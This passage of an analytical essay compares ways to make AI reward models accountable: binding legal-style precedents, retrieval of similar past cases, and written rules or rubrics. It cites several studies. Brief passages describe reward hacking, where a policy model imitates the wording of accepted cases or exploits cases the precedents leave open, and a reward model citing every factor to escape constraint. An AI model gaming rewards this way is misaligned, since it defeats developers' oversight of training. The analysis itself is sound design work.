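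The ordering is also incomplete, because precedents leave some pairs undecided, and it can even be circular. Suppose that annotators have ranked stating uncertainty above brevity, brevity above politeness, and politeness above stating uncertainty. Under Horty's definition, a case base is inconsistent only if two decisions directly reverse each other, and no two of these do. But if three outputs each have just one of these advantages, the one that states uncertainty must outscore the brief one, the brief one must outscore the polite one, and the polite one must outscore the one that states uncertainty. No set of scores can satisfy all three conditions. Courts do not face this problem, because they decide one dispute at a time and do not have to score every litigant on a common scale. A developer would have to search the case base for cycles as well as contradictions, and have someone overrule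 a decision in each one found.

#### What could score the open cases

In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) treat a case base as a classifier with three possible outputs: 1 when the plaintiff must win, 0 when the defendant must win, and a question mark when either result would be consistent. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier fits all its cases and obeys a condition they call two-way monotonicity. Under this condition, the side that wins a case would still win if the case gained factors in that side's favour or lost factors against it.

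The reason model first reduces each precedent to the stated reason and the opposing factors. In the worked example, the accepted response becomes one that answers the question, is too long and makes a needless referral. Its statement of uncertainty is dropped because the reviewer didn't rely on it. The classifier must accept this reduced response, and by monotonicity it must also accept response A, which has one fewer fault.

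Their theorem guarantees that some scorer can follow every precedent in a consistent case base, but many different scorers will. One of them rejects every answer that the precedents do not force it to accept. That scorer would be useless for training, because it would reject both excellent and dreadful answers to a new kind of question.

A more practical design would keep an ordinary reward model and put the precedents around it:

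1. A coder, human or automated, lists the factors in the new output.
2. A program tests the output against every precedent.
3. If a precedent forces a verdict, the learned score has to stay on the required side of the threshold.
4. If no precedent does, the learned score stands and the record marks the case as open.

The learned part still supplies the exact number in every case, even the forced ones. It could be the kind of model that developers train now, with extra penalties for violating a precedent. But a model that only adds up a weight for each factor will not always work. Suppose reviewers accept an overlong response with a needless referral because it both answers the question and states its uncertainty. They reject a second response that answers the question but is overlong, and a third that states its uncertainty but makes a needless referral. These decisions are consistent, since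 only the first concerns the two merits together. If the weights are simply added, the rejections require excess length to outweigh answering, and the needless referral to outweigh stating uncertainty. The two faults combined must then outweigh the two merits combined, but the acceptance requires the opposite. The scorer therefore has to be able to give some factors more weight in combination.

The two binding models can't use the nearest precedent to decide an open case because they have no way to measure which is nearest. Prakken lists the relevant differences between a new case and each precedent, which are those that would justify departing from the precedent. He proves that when two precedents have opposite outcomes and neither forces a result, neither list of differences contains the other. Suppose a response D matches B except that it has an insulting tone instead of a false fact.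 It differs from the accepted precedent by the insult and from the rejected B by the missing false fact. Deciding which difference is smaller would require weights from outside the two models.

A person could also decide the open cases. Each decision would become a precedent with a stated reason, and similar cases would no longer be open. People could not do this for every output in a training run, but they could start with the kinds of open case that come up most often. Open cases also deserve attention because of reward hacking, since any exploits that precedents don't block will be found there or in the coding of factors.

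### Features that come in degrees

"Overlong" is a judgment about word count, which is a dimension. The result model extends easily to dimensions. A precedent forces its outcome when the new case is at least as favourable to that outcome on every dimension.

Prakken's example is about whether people who move abroad for a time have changed their tax residence. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both support a change. In the precedent, a person who stayed abroad for 30 months and earned 60% of their income there was found to have changed residence. The next person stays for 24 months and earns 75% of their income abroad. The result model does not require the same decision, because 24 months is less than 30.

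Suppose, however, that the first court had said 12 months was enough for somebody earning 60% abroad. The second person meets both thresholds, so the precedent should decide the case. In Horty's first version of the reason model for dimensions, it did not. The second person's stay was shorter than the 30 months in the precedent, which was enough to distinguish the case regardless of what the first court had said about 12 months. Horty acknowledges in *Modifying the reason model* that adding dimensions had made the reason model equivalent to the result model, and he proposes a repair.

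Prakken examines other approaches, the simplest of which compares the new case with the figures in the court's ruling instead of the facts of the precedent. Since 24 months exceeds 12 and 75% exceeds 60%, the ruling forces a change. This works well when the court has given a figure for every dimension, but courts often mention only some dimensions.

Rigoni's 2018 proposal, which Prakken reconstructs, handles partial rulings by giving each dimension a switching point. For instance, stays of 18 months or more might favour a change, stays of six months or less might oppose it, and those in between might favour neither side. Each value then behaves like an ordinary factor. Prakken objects that people often cannot say in advance which side a value favours, because this depends on the rest of the case.

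His own alternative needs only the direction of each dimension and ignores any dimension that the ruling does not mention. It is easier to apply but cruder. If the ruling says only that 12 months is enough, the alternative forces a change for somebody who stayed 24 months and earned 50% abroad, even though a court might have wanted to treat the lower income share as an exception.

A reward model's reviewers would face the same choice over length. Suppose a reviewer accepts a 900-word answer and records no reason. Under the result model, the precedent does not settle whether to accept an otherwise identical 901-word answer. If the reviewer had written that up to 1,200 words was acceptable for that kind of question, the precedent would cover otherwise identical answers of any length up to that limit.

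Bench-Capon and Atkinson consider all this unnecessarily complicated. In their account, dimensions help decide whether a factor is present, and precedents then constrain the decision only through factors. A coder would first decide whether 901 words is too long for the question, and the original reason model would then apply the precedents. This keeps the formal test simple, but the coder may already have made the decision that matters, as with CATO's thresholds for disclosures.

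Precedents can guide that earlier step as well. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* describes a way of drawing a line between them. In one trade secret case, the defendant saved 8 months and $500,000 by using the plaintiff's information, and in another, 24 months and $100,000. Both courts found that the defendant had gained a competitive advantage. A new defendant saves 18 months and $300,000. A fortiori reasoning gives no answer, since the new case is weaker than the first precedent on money and weaker than the second on time. But a straight line passes through the two precedents:

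4 × money + time = 28

with money in units of $100,000 and time in months. The new case comes to 4 × 3 + 18 = 30, which is above the line, so the defendant gained an advantage. The paper notes that lowering the constant from 28 to 26 would bring in a further case. Nothing in the two precedents requires a straight line, either. The method gives a reasonable answer to a case that binding precedent leaves open, and another court could draw the line elsewhere without contradicting anything.

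### Whether a new factor always permits an escape

A critic may doubt that such precedents bind much, since a single new factor on the losing side was enough to release the reviewer in response B. Bench-Capon considers it "all too easy" to avoid a precedent on the result model when there are as many factors as in CATO, and thinks the reason model only partly solves the problem. The *Bribed* example from CATO supports this. Prakken tests it against *Deceived* and *NoMeasures* and finds that the result model forces neither outcome. He then supposes that the plaintiff in *Deceived* won because of the deception alone. That makes *Deceived* a stronger precedent in general, but it still cannot decide *Bribed*, which involved no deception.

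Precedents settle a smaller share of possible responses as the number of factors grows. In the worked example, five factors allow 32 combinations. The original precedent and the rejection of B together settle 24 of them on the reason model and 12 on the result model. Adding ten factors that no reviewer has yet weighed, five on each side, raises the number of combinations to 32,768. The same two decisions then settle 768 of them on the reason model, or about 2%, and 384 on the result model. Real outputs would not be spread evenly over these combinations, and a real case base would hold far more than two decisions. Even so, a long list of factors requires either a great many precedents or a way to compare cases one issue at a time, as Bench-Capon recommends.

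Distinguishing a precedent also constrains later decisions. The reviewer who rejected B for its false fact had to reject C. Mullins, following Horty, points out that each distinction always adds to the rankings in the case base and so leaves later courts with less freedom overall. This discourages frivolous distinctions. Suppose a reviewer wants to reject a response that answers the question well, and the only new feature available is a semicolon. The reviewer could use it only if the list of factors counted a semicolon as a fault. Even then, the reward model would have to reject every response with a semicolon and no merits beyond those of the first. Either these rejections would soon be obviously absurd, or a later reviewer would contradict the record.

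A decision binds later scores less when the reviewer gives a long reason for it. If a reviewer rejects a response because it is overlong, contains a semicolon and makes a needless referral, the decision binds the reward model only in cases where all three faults recur. A reward model that wrote its own reasons could minimize this constraint by always citing every factor on the winning side, and the reason model would then constrain its scores no more than the result model does. To prevent this, developers could require the shortest reason that the reviewer considers sufficient, though they would have to take the reviewer's word for what that was.

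Another way to avoid a precedent is to rewrite the reason in the old case, which Mullins calls restrictive reinterpretation. For example, English law once prevented employees from holding their employer liable for injuries caused by a fellow employee. The House of Lords avoided the older cases by reading them as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. In the worked example, a reviewer who wanted to reject A could say that the original response won because it both answered and stated its uncertainty. A has only one of those merits, so the precedent would no longer force acceptance.

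Mullins proves that if courts may rewrite the reasons for past decisions without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. He therefore treats rewriting as a restricted form of overruling. It removes rankings from the case base, whereas distinguishing adds them, but it cannot change who won the old case or invent facts that the case lacked. Horty considers it simply overruling. On either view, a reward model should not be able to rewrite a stored reason while scoring a new output. If the developer keeps the original wording and requires separate approval for any change, an auditor can tell when somebody has weakened a precedent.

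A less obvious way to avoid a precedent is to change how absent features are coded. The reason model forced acceptance of A because silence about uncertainty did not count as a fault. If a coder listed "fails to state uncertainty" as a factor for rejection, A would have a fault that the precedent lacked, and the reviewer could reject it for that. Prakken shows that adding such negative factors does not change what the result model forces but can change what the reason model forces. There is no general rule for when to add them. Mullins observes that the absence of bribery does not help the defendant in a trade secret case. Prakken mentions a proposal by Rissland and Ashley to count an absence against a side only when a judge has said that it does. Reviewers could apply the same rule, which would at least prevent a coder from adding the factor just to avoid an awkward precedent.

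Horty replies to the general objection that precedent was never supposed to settle everything. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) describes the common law as a system in which earlier decisions constrain later courts but leave them free to respond creatively to new situations. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* argues that courts are best seen as building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, with each court contributing in the cases that come before it. On this view, the freedom to reject B for its false fact is a strength, because the first reviewer had never seen a false fact and was in no position to decide how much one should matter.

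This is a good answer for courts, where a judge decides the cases that precedent leaves open, publishes reasons and may face an appeal. In the design above, a learned scorer decides them, without giving reasons that anyone can check. Whether binding precedent makes a reward model accountable therefore depends heavily on what share of its scores the precedents determine. A developer could measure that share on real outputs before claiming that the case base governs the scores. If it were 2%, almost all of the training signal would be as opaque as before, even though the citations were binding.

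## The view that similar past cases should guide the score

Binding precedents leave many outputs undecided, and someone has to list the factors in every case before the tests can run. Many builders of AI systems take a looser approach, storing past cases as ordinary text with their labels, retrieving the ones most similar to a new case, and letting a person or a language model reason from them. Every new case has nearest neighbours, so there are always past cases to reason from, and nobody has to agree in advance on which features count.

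Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Lawyers find precedents through indexes compiled by experts, and no such index exists for online comments or AI answers. But Chen and Zhang (2025) point out in *Case Law Grounding* that a comment or an answer contains its facts in its own words, so the distance between embeddings can serve as a rough measure of relevance.

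Proponents of this view prefer cases to written rules because rules are unclear in borderline cases, people interpret them differently, and communities leave many of their norms unwritten. A past decision shows how a standard was applied. But similar texts may differ in the one respect that matters, as No. 87 and the deposit case do.

### Building a collection of cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build a case base for questions people ask an AI system, and illustrate it with legal advice. They started with 33 seed questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The company has millions of American users, sells user data and shows advertisements.

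Twenty legal experts then discussed the seed questions in six online workshops. They considered five types of response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites facts and laws, and a follow-up question. The experts said which types were appropriate and what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended on things like where the company operated, whether children played, and whether the advertisers collected data too. Feng and colleagues call these "key dimensions", but they are closer to the questions a lawyer would ask before answering than to HYPO's dimensions, because they need not favour one outcome as they rise or fall.

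GPT-4 then wrote new cases by varying one dimension at a time. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data separately, or collect data and share it with the company. HYPO's hypotheticals worked in much the same way. Such near-copies are useful as precedents because if two of them receive different verdicts, that shows the varied fact matters.

The verdicts come from the public, through crowd workers who rate each type of response from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, for possible harm to themselves, and for possible harm to others who ask the same question. They can also edit a case that makes no sense. Feng and colleagues consider a case a weak precedent if people have no firm view about it or if it leaves out an important fact.

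This division of labour lets experts decide what is relevant without also deciding what is acceptable. The collection is separate from any particular model, so a developer can reuse it with the next one. But the raters give numbers without reasons, so an auditor would know which dimensions the experts considered important but not which ones influenced the raters. The paper proposes a process with preliminary examples and does not test whether the cases improve an AI system's answers.

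### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang did test whether past cases lead to better decisions than written rules. Their method has three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A program finds the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case.
2. **Selection.** A person or a language model marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. **Derivation.** The most common outcome among the selected precedents becomes the verdict. In a tie, the closest case decides.

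They compared this with rules in five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to keep or remove a comment: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask for opinions on their personal conflicts. The other two were people who had seen toxic posts online, divided by whether they had been targets themselves, and their task was to rate posts for toxicity from 1 to 5. They recruited 35 participants through Reddit and 60 through Prolific, a survey platform. Some participants worked from past cases, and others from the community's guidelines or a list of rating instructions. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the moderators had done or, for toxicity, the group's average rating rounded to a whole number.

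In the automated version, OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview selected the precedents, and text-embedding-3-large produced the embeddings. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using cases instead of rules.

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
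| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large and all in the same direction, but some of the samples are tiny. Each participant judged a batch of ten cases, and the study had only one batch for r/Coronavirus and two for r/Games, so the 23.3-point gain for people on r/Coronavirus comes from ten comments. The precedents also came from the same moderators and raters who supplied the correct answers, so the experiment can't show that their standards are good. It does show that past decisions convey a group's actual standards better than its published rules do, and conveying those standards matters most for a reward model that is supposed to reproduce its reviewers' judgments.

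#### What binding added

After selecting precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the most common outcome among those precedents. In the four groups where cases had led to better verdicts than rules, participants' own verdicts were not significantly better than those based on rules. The gain appeared only when the most common outcome among the selected precedents determined the verdict.

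This is some support for making precedents binding, but in a much weaker sense than Horty's. Participants could not select a set of precedents and then ignore it, but they could exclude any retrieved case without giving a reason, whereas Horty's models limit when a court may distinguish. Chen and Zhang also compared each version with the rules, not directly with the other version, so the benefit of binding is less certain than the benefit of cases. They did not try the free version on a language model because the retrieved cases would not all fit into one prompt. Current models accept much longer prompts, so somebody could now run that test.

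r/AmItheAsshole was the exception twice over. Binding precedents gave people no significant advantage there, yet their free verdicts beat the rules by 20.0 points. Chen and Zhang suggest that the community is unusually permissive. Its moderators lean towards leniency even when they suspect that a story is invented, so there may be less ambiguity for cases to resolve. That might explain why binding precedents added little, but not why reading the same cases freely helped so much. Perhaps people picked up the general leniency from the whole set of decisions, while a count of selected precedents only repeated individual outcomes. With 30 comments from this community, it could also be chance.

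#### What the record leaves out

The method produces a list of selected cases, with no explanation of why they apply or why the others don't. Chen and Zhang left out explanations to save labour. A reward model's record in this form would lack what someone objecting to a score most needs. No. 87 could be marked "not relevant" and dropped, and nobody would learn that the reason was the country.

The prompt that asks the language model whether a past case is relevant also includes the moderator's decision on that case. A model already leaning towards removing a comment could mark the removals as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, and the count would then support its initial leaning. Using a separate prompt for each case prevents the model from deliberately balancing the set, but it doesn't prevent this bias.

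If the selector finds no applicable precedent, the closest retrieved case still determines the verdict. A reward model that cites precedents would do better to mark the new case as open. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) notes that the method also treats the stored decisions as correct. A mislabelled case can therefore push the verdict toward the wrong answer.

Retrieving more cases gives an auditor more to read. Accuracy levelled off at about three to five cases in two of the groups, but in r/Games it was still rising at ten. Retrieving very few cases was unreliable, partly because sometimes none of them had the right outcome, so even a perfect selector could not have chosen one.

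### Letting the cases vote

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that does not use the selector. The system retrieves the 16 cases nearest to a new post. Each case votes for its own label if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold, which is set separately for each stored case and is higher when the case's risk is only implied. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post sensibly goes to a human reviewer.

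They tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four risk levels. Averaged over the four levels, its precision (the share of posts given a label that were labelled correctly) was 84.6%, and its recall (the share of posts that should have a label that received it) was 83.9%. A language model fine-tuned for the task reached 77.2% and 76.6%. A policy change then altered the correct labels for a fifth of the posts. With an updated case library, the voting system still reached 82.9% and 82.8%, while the fine-tuned model fell to 65.1% and 65.6%. Retraining on the new labels would presumably have restored much of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but relabelling cases is quicker and leaves a list of exactly what changed.

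An auditor can confirm exactly how the cited cases led to the verdict by recounting the votes. It is much harder to check why those cases were the nearest, because that depends on the embeddings. Cosine similarity gives one number for the whole comparison and doesn't identify the shared features.

The choice of text to embed mattered a great deal. In a smaller test with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts, embedding the original posts gave a precision of 66.0% on the safe ones. Precision rose to 85.6% when a specially trained model called NoteCap first rewrote each post under fixed headings for quoted evidence, main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression. Lu and colleagues needed 100,000 annotated posts to train NoteCap. Although the system has no list of factors, somebody had to decide what a description of a case should contain.

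The rewriting also affects whether citations are repeatable. When NoteCap did the rewriting, the five nearest cases never changed across five runs, but with GPT-6.1-sol they changed at least once for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. A reward model with unstable descriptions could give an output the same score twice but cite different precedents each time.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness of voting. Many near-copies of one case can outvote all the others, and if the copies share an annotator's error, the result will repeat it. A label can also win simply because the library contains more cases with it. HYPO avoided this problem by ignoring how many untrumped cases each side had.

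### Weighting cases by distance

Equal votes treat a close precedent and a barely similar one alike. DA-RAC, a method from researchers at Microsoft, gives closer cases more weight. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *DA-RAC*, define the distance between a new case and a precedent as

d = α × d_emb + (1 − α) × d_struct

The first part, d_emb, is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The second part, d_struct, compares the structure of the reasoning. A program draws each text as a graph whose links stand for causes, contrasts and conditions, then counts the cheapest set of edits that turns one graph into the other. The setting α determines how much each part counts. The weight of precedent i among the k nearest is

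wᵢ = e^(−λdᵢ) / (e^(−λd₁) + … + e^(−λdₖ))

where a larger λ concentrates the weight on the closest cases. Suppose No. 87 is at a distance of 0.2 from the deposit answer, and Nos. 212 and 340 are both at 0.6. With λ = 1, No. 87 gets a weight of 0.43 and the other two get 0.57 between them. If the weights were votes, the answer would be unacceptable by a narrow margin. With λ = 3, No. 87 gets 0.62 and the verdict flips. A weighted vote does have an advantage over binding precedent, since it yields a graded number that training can use. But the number depends on a setting that the precedents themselves give no reason to prefer.

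DA-RAC uses the weights more modestly. It puts the five nearest precedents, ordered by weight, into the prompt of a judge model, which then chooses between two answers. Separately, it calculates a difficulty score from the same weights and from whether an unaided judge agreed with people on each precedent. A developer could use this score to send hard cases to a person.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DA-RAC chose the correct answer 91.3% of the time. The same model scored 70.0% without precedents, 74.7% with a written rubric and 52.0% with randomly chosen precedents. Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant precedents help the judge and irrelevant ones mislead it.

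There are strong reasons for caution. The test used only 50 items, each judged in three runs, so the lead over the unaided judge is between ten and eleven items per run. A more serious problem is that every human label in the benchmark is 0, so a program that always answered 0 would score 100%. The results therefore don't show whether the judge has learned to compare answers or only to answer 0. Copying the precedents' labels is probably not the whole explanation, since random precedents would have carried the same label and yet lowered the score. But a judge might copy more readily from examples that resemble the current question. Swapping the order of the answers in half the items, and changing the labels to match, would help to separate the two explanations.

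The results with a stronger judge were also less clear. GPT-5.1 scored 84.7% with DA-RAC and 72.7% without precedents, but it scored 76.0% with random precedents, so irrelevant cases no longer lowered the score. With a fixed set of varied precedents, it scored 80.7%, which was not significantly worse than with DA-RAC.

The experiments retrieved precedents using only the embeddings of the users' instructions, so the accuracy figures do not test the structural half of the distance. The candidate answers did not affect which precedents the judge saw. To justify a score, a citation needs to show that the answers share a merit or fault, but a citation from this version of DA-RAC shows only that somebody once asked a similar question.

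Mazzoni and Failla (2026) provide better evidence on relevance in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They tested two models that return a choice or a probability without writing any text. The task was to identify which rule, if any, a post had broken. Adding the five nearest past cases to the written rules raised the accuracy of one model, Jev, by 12.4, 5.2 and 22.2 percentage points in three tests. The other, Laya, lost 1.4 points in the first test and gained 1.4 and 9.3 in the others. On a separate task, detecting offensive tweets, the nearest cases cut Laya's accuracy from 74.5% to 52.9%, and it flagged far more tweets as offensive. Relevant precedents can evidently make some models less accurate, so a developer has to test the case base with the particular model that will use it.

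### One user's past choices

Past cases can also go straight into a reward model's input. *Relic* (2025), which concerns reward models for Indic languages with little training data, gives the general form:

score = r(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x; y)

Here r is the reward model, each xᵢ is a retrieved question, yᵢ is its answer, x is the new question, and y is the answer to score. Retrieving different examples can change the score without changing the reward model's parameters.

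Some reward models use this idea to learn what a particular person likes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba developed P-GenRM, which reads three of a user's past choices between two answers, along with any preferences the user has stated. It writes a description of the user, derives weighted criteria, and scores each new answer against them. When one user asked for music, it gave helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100 and factual accuracy 20. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, accuracy and nuance together received 25, and a new criterion for philosophical openness received 15.

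On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, P-GenRM predicted the user's choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method of the same size. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of past choices, rising from 59.8% with one to 64.6% with two, though a fourth brought no further gain. When Zhang and colleagues combined 16 scores based on the user's own choices with eight based on the choices of users with similar tastes, accuracy rose to 75.9%, but the eight scores from similar users alone gave only 66.9%.

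P-GenRM's written analysis sometimes mentions a particular past choice, such as the user preferring a short reply to a longer one, which is close to a citation. But P-GenRM turns the choices into a general profile before it scores anything, and it has no step for explaining why a contrary choice doesn't apply. The score also doesn't have to follow the past choices.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that putting past choices in the prompt is insufficient, and proposes training the reward model further while it is in use. Even if this improves accuracy, it moves information from readable cases back into the model's parameters, where an auditor can't look it up.

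### Judges that keep earlier verdicts

A judge model with a memory could build its own case base as it works. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most judges with memory keep only notes on the evaluation in progress, and few carry experience from one case to the next. FACT-AUDIT is one of the few. It collects cases where a model's fact-checking failed and uses them to design further tests. An earlier survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), describes two systems, PersRM-R1 and FSPO, that store a user's preference labels or examples and reuse them in later judgments for that user.

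Other systems condense old verdicts into guidelines. *CyberJurors* (2026) simulates juries for disputes between online buyers and sellers. A language model reads the decisions and reasons of 17 human jurors in each past dispute and writes general norms from them. The system compares each new precedent with the stored ones to keep the norms consistent. *VERDICT* (2026), which predicts court judgments, turns archived precedents into short directives, each tied to a statute and stored with its supporting cases.

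A guideline is quicker to read than the cases behind it, but it is a model's interpretation of them and may be broader than any of the original decisions justifies. The ruling about the snail raised the same difficulty. VERDICT keeps the supporting cases attached, so a reader can at least check the guideline against them.

### Use in training

Chen and Zhang's method, the voting system from Xiaohongshu and DA-RAC made or judged decisions in tests but did not supply rewards. P-GenRM's developers did use it to train a model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In one run it scored answers during reinforcement learning, and in another it chose the better answer in each training pair. Three other language models then rated the results from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user. The average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 with reinforcement learning and to 3.32 with the chosen pairs.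 Models with 70 and 72 billion parameters that had not received this training scored 3.16 and 3.21.

These figures show that a reward model conditioned on past choices can work in training. It is unclear whether the past choices caused the improvement, because the comparison did not include a model trained with an ordinary reward model on the same data.

*MemReward* (2026) uses past cases more directly to produce rewards. When only some answers have labels, it links similar questions in a graph and trains a network to predict the missing rewards from labelled neighbours. In one example, four of the seven nearest past questions had mostly correct answers, and the network scored all eight new answers between 0.78 and 0.98. On 3,329 test questions, the language model trained with these rewards correctly answered 246 that a comparison model got wrong, and missed 201 that the comparison model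 got right, for a net gain of 45 questions, or 1.4%. These rewards concern whether an answer is correct, which is usually easier to settle than whether it is acceptable.

Unlike tests with fixed examples, training also exposes retrieval to reward hacking. If the reward depends on resemblance to accepted cases, the language model may learn to imitate their wording or structure without their merits, and each citation would still point to a real case that looks similar. Systems that retrieve by the user's question alone avoid this exploit, because the answer can't affect which cases are retrieved, but their citations then do less to justify the score.

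## The view that written rules should come first

Those who put written rules first think a reward model's scores should rest on rules, with past cases as illustrations at most. One such rule might be that an answer must not present one country's law as certain when the user has not named a country. Someone who wants to know how the model will treat an answer about rental deposits could then read the rule instead of working out what separates cases 87, 212 and 340.

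Supporters of putting written rules first have good arguments. People can read a rule before anyone applies it, and people who would never read thousands of labelled answers can debate a page of rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise run by Anthropic in which about 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 principles for an AI system and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Some proposals contradicted each other, but contradictions between written principles are much easier to spot than contradictions between labels in a large case base. An auditor can also check an output against one criterion at a time.

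Rules may also handle new situations better than cases do. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that judges settling one dispute tend to treat its facts as typical, and so make law that suits that dispute but serves later ones badly. They may also spoil a rule that is right 99% of the time by concentrating on the remaining 1%. Reviewers who label outputs one by one are in much the same position. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of Schauer's argument but thinks that searching for precedents partly corrects the bias, because it shows judges other situations that their ruling will affect.

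### Whether analogy constrains anything

A more fundamental argument is that cases can't constrain a decision without rules. Alexander and Sherwin (2012), in *The Mystification of Common-Law Reasoning*, recognise only two plausible models of how judges reason, and analogy has no separate place in either. In the first, judges work out the best decision from moral and factual considerations. In the second, they also deduce results from authoritative rules.

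Sherwin gives the example of a cave that lies under one person's land but has its entrance on another's. Earlier courts have held that minerals belong to the owner of the land above them, so a court might reason that caves are like minerals and give the cave to the surface owner. But the fact that both are underground doesn't justify treating them alike. A rule that gives the surface owner everything under the land could justify it, perhaps because such a rule is easy to administer. A rule that favoured whoever could best develop the resource might instead give the cave to the owner of the entrance. Sherwin concludes that an analogy is either an intuition, which justifies nothing, or an unstated rule, so precedents bind later courts only through the rules they contain.

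The view that written rules should come first is a serious challenge to a reward model that cites cases. The record for the deposit answer groups a question about rent with questions about inheritance and dismissal, and sets aside another question about rent. That grouping makes sense only if the user's country matters and the subject doesn't. If the reward model is applying that rule, an auditor would prefer to see the rule, and otherwise the citations don't justify the score. The objection is strongest against systems that retrieve cases by the distance between embeddings, because a short distance between two cases isn't a reason to score them alike.

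The philosopher Grant Lamond replies that courts do not treat precedents as rules. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient to return it because they paid nothing, even though they acted in good faith. If this ruling set a rule for everyone who receives trust property without paying, the next such recipient would have to return it too. But if that person had already used the property as security for a loan, a court could distinguish the precedent and let them keep it. Even a lower court could distinguish a higher court's ruling in this way. This power would be strange if precedents were rules, because a rule is usually meant to treat a whole class of cases alike despite their differences.

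Lamond (2005), in *Do precedents create rules?*, proposes instead that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. The reason model turns this idea into a formal test.

Lamond's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that precedents might have very little force if a later court that thinks one was wrong could seize on any difference, for instance that the new case is about land and the old one was not. Lamond answers that the difference must make the case against the earlier result stronger than it was on the original facts. If land raises no special concern, the court has to follow the precedent. This assumes that judges can make such comparisons, and Alexander had already argued in 1989 that they generally can't. Under the reason model, courts avoid this difficulty by checking only whether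 the new case has a listed factor, absent from the precedent, that favors the side that lost the earlier case. But somebody has to write the list, so even binding cases depend on something written down in advance.

McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that Lamond misdescribes Joseph Raz's influential version of the rules account. Raz lets later courts narrow a rule as long as the earlier results still stand. Precedents understood this way permit exactly the same decisions as the reason model. Whether precedents are rules therefore matters less to an auditor than whether a later decision-maker may add exceptions to them.

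Alexander and Sherwin develop their argument in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning*. In a review of the book, Priel objects that they expect a constraint to determine a single answer. An analogy can rule out some options and leave others open, as a binding case base does. Alexander and Sherwin are right that similarity means nothing without a standard of relevance, but that standard can be a list of factors with a partial ranking rather than a complete rule.

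### From rules to rewards

In this context, a constitution is a list of general principles for an AI system. As He and colleagues explain, Anthropic's original method, constitutional AI, uses these principles to train a model. The model first answers harmful requests, and a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle. The model revises its answers accordingly, and developers train a new model on the revisions. The new model then writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that better follows another randomly chosen principle. These choices, called preference labels, supply the reward for further training.

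The principles in the constitution are public, but someone who objects to a score can read all of them and still not know which one counted against them, because the score comes with no indication of which principle it was based on.

A rubric can stay closer to the score. A judge model marks an output on each criterion, and a program multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results. The table applies this method to the deposit answer. The marks are invented, and the weights are the defaults from a rubric in Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a study from OpenAI. (That rubric adjusts the weights for legal questions, but the defaults are enough to show the arithmetic.)

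| Criterion | Weight | Mark (0 to 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils the task | 30% | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Follows instructions and format | 15% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Accurate and plausible | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Concise | 15% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Clear | 10% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Appropriate tone | 5% | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Safe and ethical | 5% | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.72** |

This gives training an exact score, which binding precedents can't do, and lets an objector see which mark to dispute. Raising the mark for accuracy from 0.2 to 0.9 would raise the score from 0.72 to 0.86. But 0.72 is a high score for an answer that conflicts with the cited precedents. Even with no marks for accuracy, the answer would get 0.68 because it is short, clear and polite.

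A developer could fix this with a gate, a rule that caps the total when an output has a particular fault. A cap of 0.2 for stating one country's law as certain would reproduce the score in the original record. But someone would first have to realize that the rubric needs this gate, probably from a case like No. 212. The weights also need a justification, since the rubric doesn't explain why accuracy should count for 20% rather than 40%.

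### Finding a rubric for an existing reward model

Sodhi and colleagues did not write their rubrics by hand. They developed a method called ARGO, which searches for a rubric that makes a judge model reproduce the preferences of an existing reward model. For a pair of answers, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the first answer being better, and q the probability that the judge gives when it follows the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric with the smallest average value of

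p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

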